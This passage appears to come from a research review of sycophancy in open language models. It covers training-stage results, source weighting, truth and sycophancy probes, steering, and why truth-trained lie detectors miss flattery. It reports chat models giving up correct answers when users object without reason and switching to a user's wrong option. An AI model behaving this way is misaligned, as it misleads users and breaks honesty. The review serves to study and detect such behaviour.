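| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
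| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The base models already agreed with stated opinions more than 70 per cent of the time, as the continuation account predicts. But approval may also have influenced the models before preference training because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, much of the supervised data came from other models that had already been through it.

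*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reached a different result from Yang's for OLMo 3 7B, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the preference stage. The difference shows how much the result depends on the test. The paper also reports on 15 models trained on preference pairs in which one model wrote the preferred replies and another the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the writer of the preferred replies was relative to the writer of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became. Preference training can therefore pass on sycophancy without any human expressing approval.

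*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this disagreement by separating how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its original answer, meaning that answer's lead. The paper measures both in log-odds on multiple-choice questions. The model changes its answer only if the claim moves it by more than this lead. Post-training made the lead 2 to 20 times as large, so a chat model may change its answer less often than its base model even when the same claim moves both equally.

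Every base model they tested already gave some sources more weight than others. For example, a professor's claim moved each model more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Across ten such comparisons, five pairs of base and chat models and four datasets, the same source had more influence before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. This is good evidence that models learn to weigh sources in pre-training. But much of the effect was probably copying, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. The base models also gave the unreliable stranger about as much weight as that bare mention. The models showed a clear discount for unreliable sources only after post-training, and it was small.

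The results differed in conversation, where the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models gave up at most 20 per cent of their answers in nearly every comparison, while the released chat models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly. When the user instead named a wrong option, chat models switched to it 61 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same claim came before the question. Weighing the evidence would not explain why some switched almost as often on their firmest answers as on their weakest.

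Yang's base models abandoned answers far more often, but they wrote free text and faced a series of rebuttals that added credentials, reasons and citations. A base model may well follow an argument but ignore a bare objection. In Yao and colleagues' results, deference to a claim in the prompt fits the continuation account, while giving in to a bare objection seems to come from assistant training. Models already gave in to bare objections after supervised fine-tuning, so the preference stage cannot be the only cause.

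### Changed answers and the truth direction

If sycophancy were a drop in one reliability variable, a probe trained on ordinary true and false claims should detect it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested this on answers to science and mathematics questions, using three steps to build each pair:

1. The researchers asked the question with no user description and recorded the model's answer, say A.
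2. They asked again after a biography of an expert who believed the answer was D. If the model switched to D, they labelled the reply sycophantic.
3. They repeated the biography and question, but the expert now believed the answer was A. The model kept A, and they labelled that reply honest.

The model agrees with the user in both replies, so a probe can separate them only by detecting that one departs from the model's original answer. However, the model was under no pressure when it gave the honest reply, so the pairs do not compare giving in to pressure with resisting it.

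Probes trained on plain claims reached an AUC of 0.74 on these pairs in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions of the truth and sycophancy probes were also less alike in the chat models. The researchers conclude that post-training makes models represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood. Qwen models showed the same change only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly, so the result depends partly on how the probes are fitted.

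The changed answers may instead be sincere updates, since every biography described an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor. If so, a truth probe should score the new answers as true, and its low AUC would not be a failure. The 70B chat model changed its answer in only 8.5 per cent of cases, mostly when it had been unsure, which fits this explanation. Repeating the experiment with users who have no expertise would help to separate sincere updates from flattery.

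### Truthfulness and resistance to pressure

Steering experiments provide further evidence that truthfulness and sycophancy are partly separate. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) challenged two small chat models after they answered correctly. Steering Gemma 3 4B along a truth direction from earlier work made both its first and second answers more accurate, but it still abandoned the same share of its correct answers. Steering along a sycophancy direction reduced that share from 41 to 34 per cent in Gemma and from 52 to 25 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B. Steering Llama along random directions also reduced the share, from 52 to 43 per cent, so about a third of its improvement may not be specific to sycophancy.

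The average cosine between the truth and sycophancy directions was −0.22, but it would be close to −1 if they were opposite ends of one scale. The attention heads that best predicted sycophancy focused on the user's objection and the model's own apology, which suggests that sycophancy is more a response to being challenged than an estimate of who knows the facts.

Some language models may represent sycophancy about facts separately from sycophancy about opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared the two in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on factual cases reached an AUC of 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained the same way reached 0.61, while one trained on opinions reached 0.92. Steering Llama with separate vectors for facts and opinions reduced opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent, compared with 14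 per cent for a combined vector.

One reliability variable can therefore explain only part of sycophancy. It could contribute to how base models weigh sources and, if the effect is real, to worse answers for less educated users. It does not explain why chat models drop firm answers when a user objects without giving a reason, or why steering the models towards truth does not prevent this.

A broader kind of speaker inference might explain more about sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces a sycophancy direction through the pre-training of two open models and reports that early versions of the direction still steered the finished models. Pre-training text contains flatterers as well as ignorant people, and a flatterer may know the right answer. Assistant training could make a model more like the flatterer without making it less confident in the right answer.

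### Lie detectors trained on plain facts

A developer might use a truth probe as a lie detector that flags replies as false based on the model's activations. An AUC of 0.62 is too low for this. If the scores of honest and sycophantic replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of honest replies, the detector would catch about 11 per cent of sycophantic ones. If 85 replies in 1,000 were sycophantic, it would flag about 10 of them along with 46 honest replies. Even with the base models' AUC of 0.74, it would catch only about 23 per cent of sycophantic replies.

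Training a probe on more kinds of falsehood helps. The general probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also worked on the sycophantic replies, but its training data included examples of each kind of lie it was tested on. The researchers recommend training on data that is as varied as possible, and warn that a new kind of deception may still go undetected. A developer should therefore test a detector on a kind of lie left out of its training data, and should not treat a high score on plain facts as evidence that it will detect flattery.
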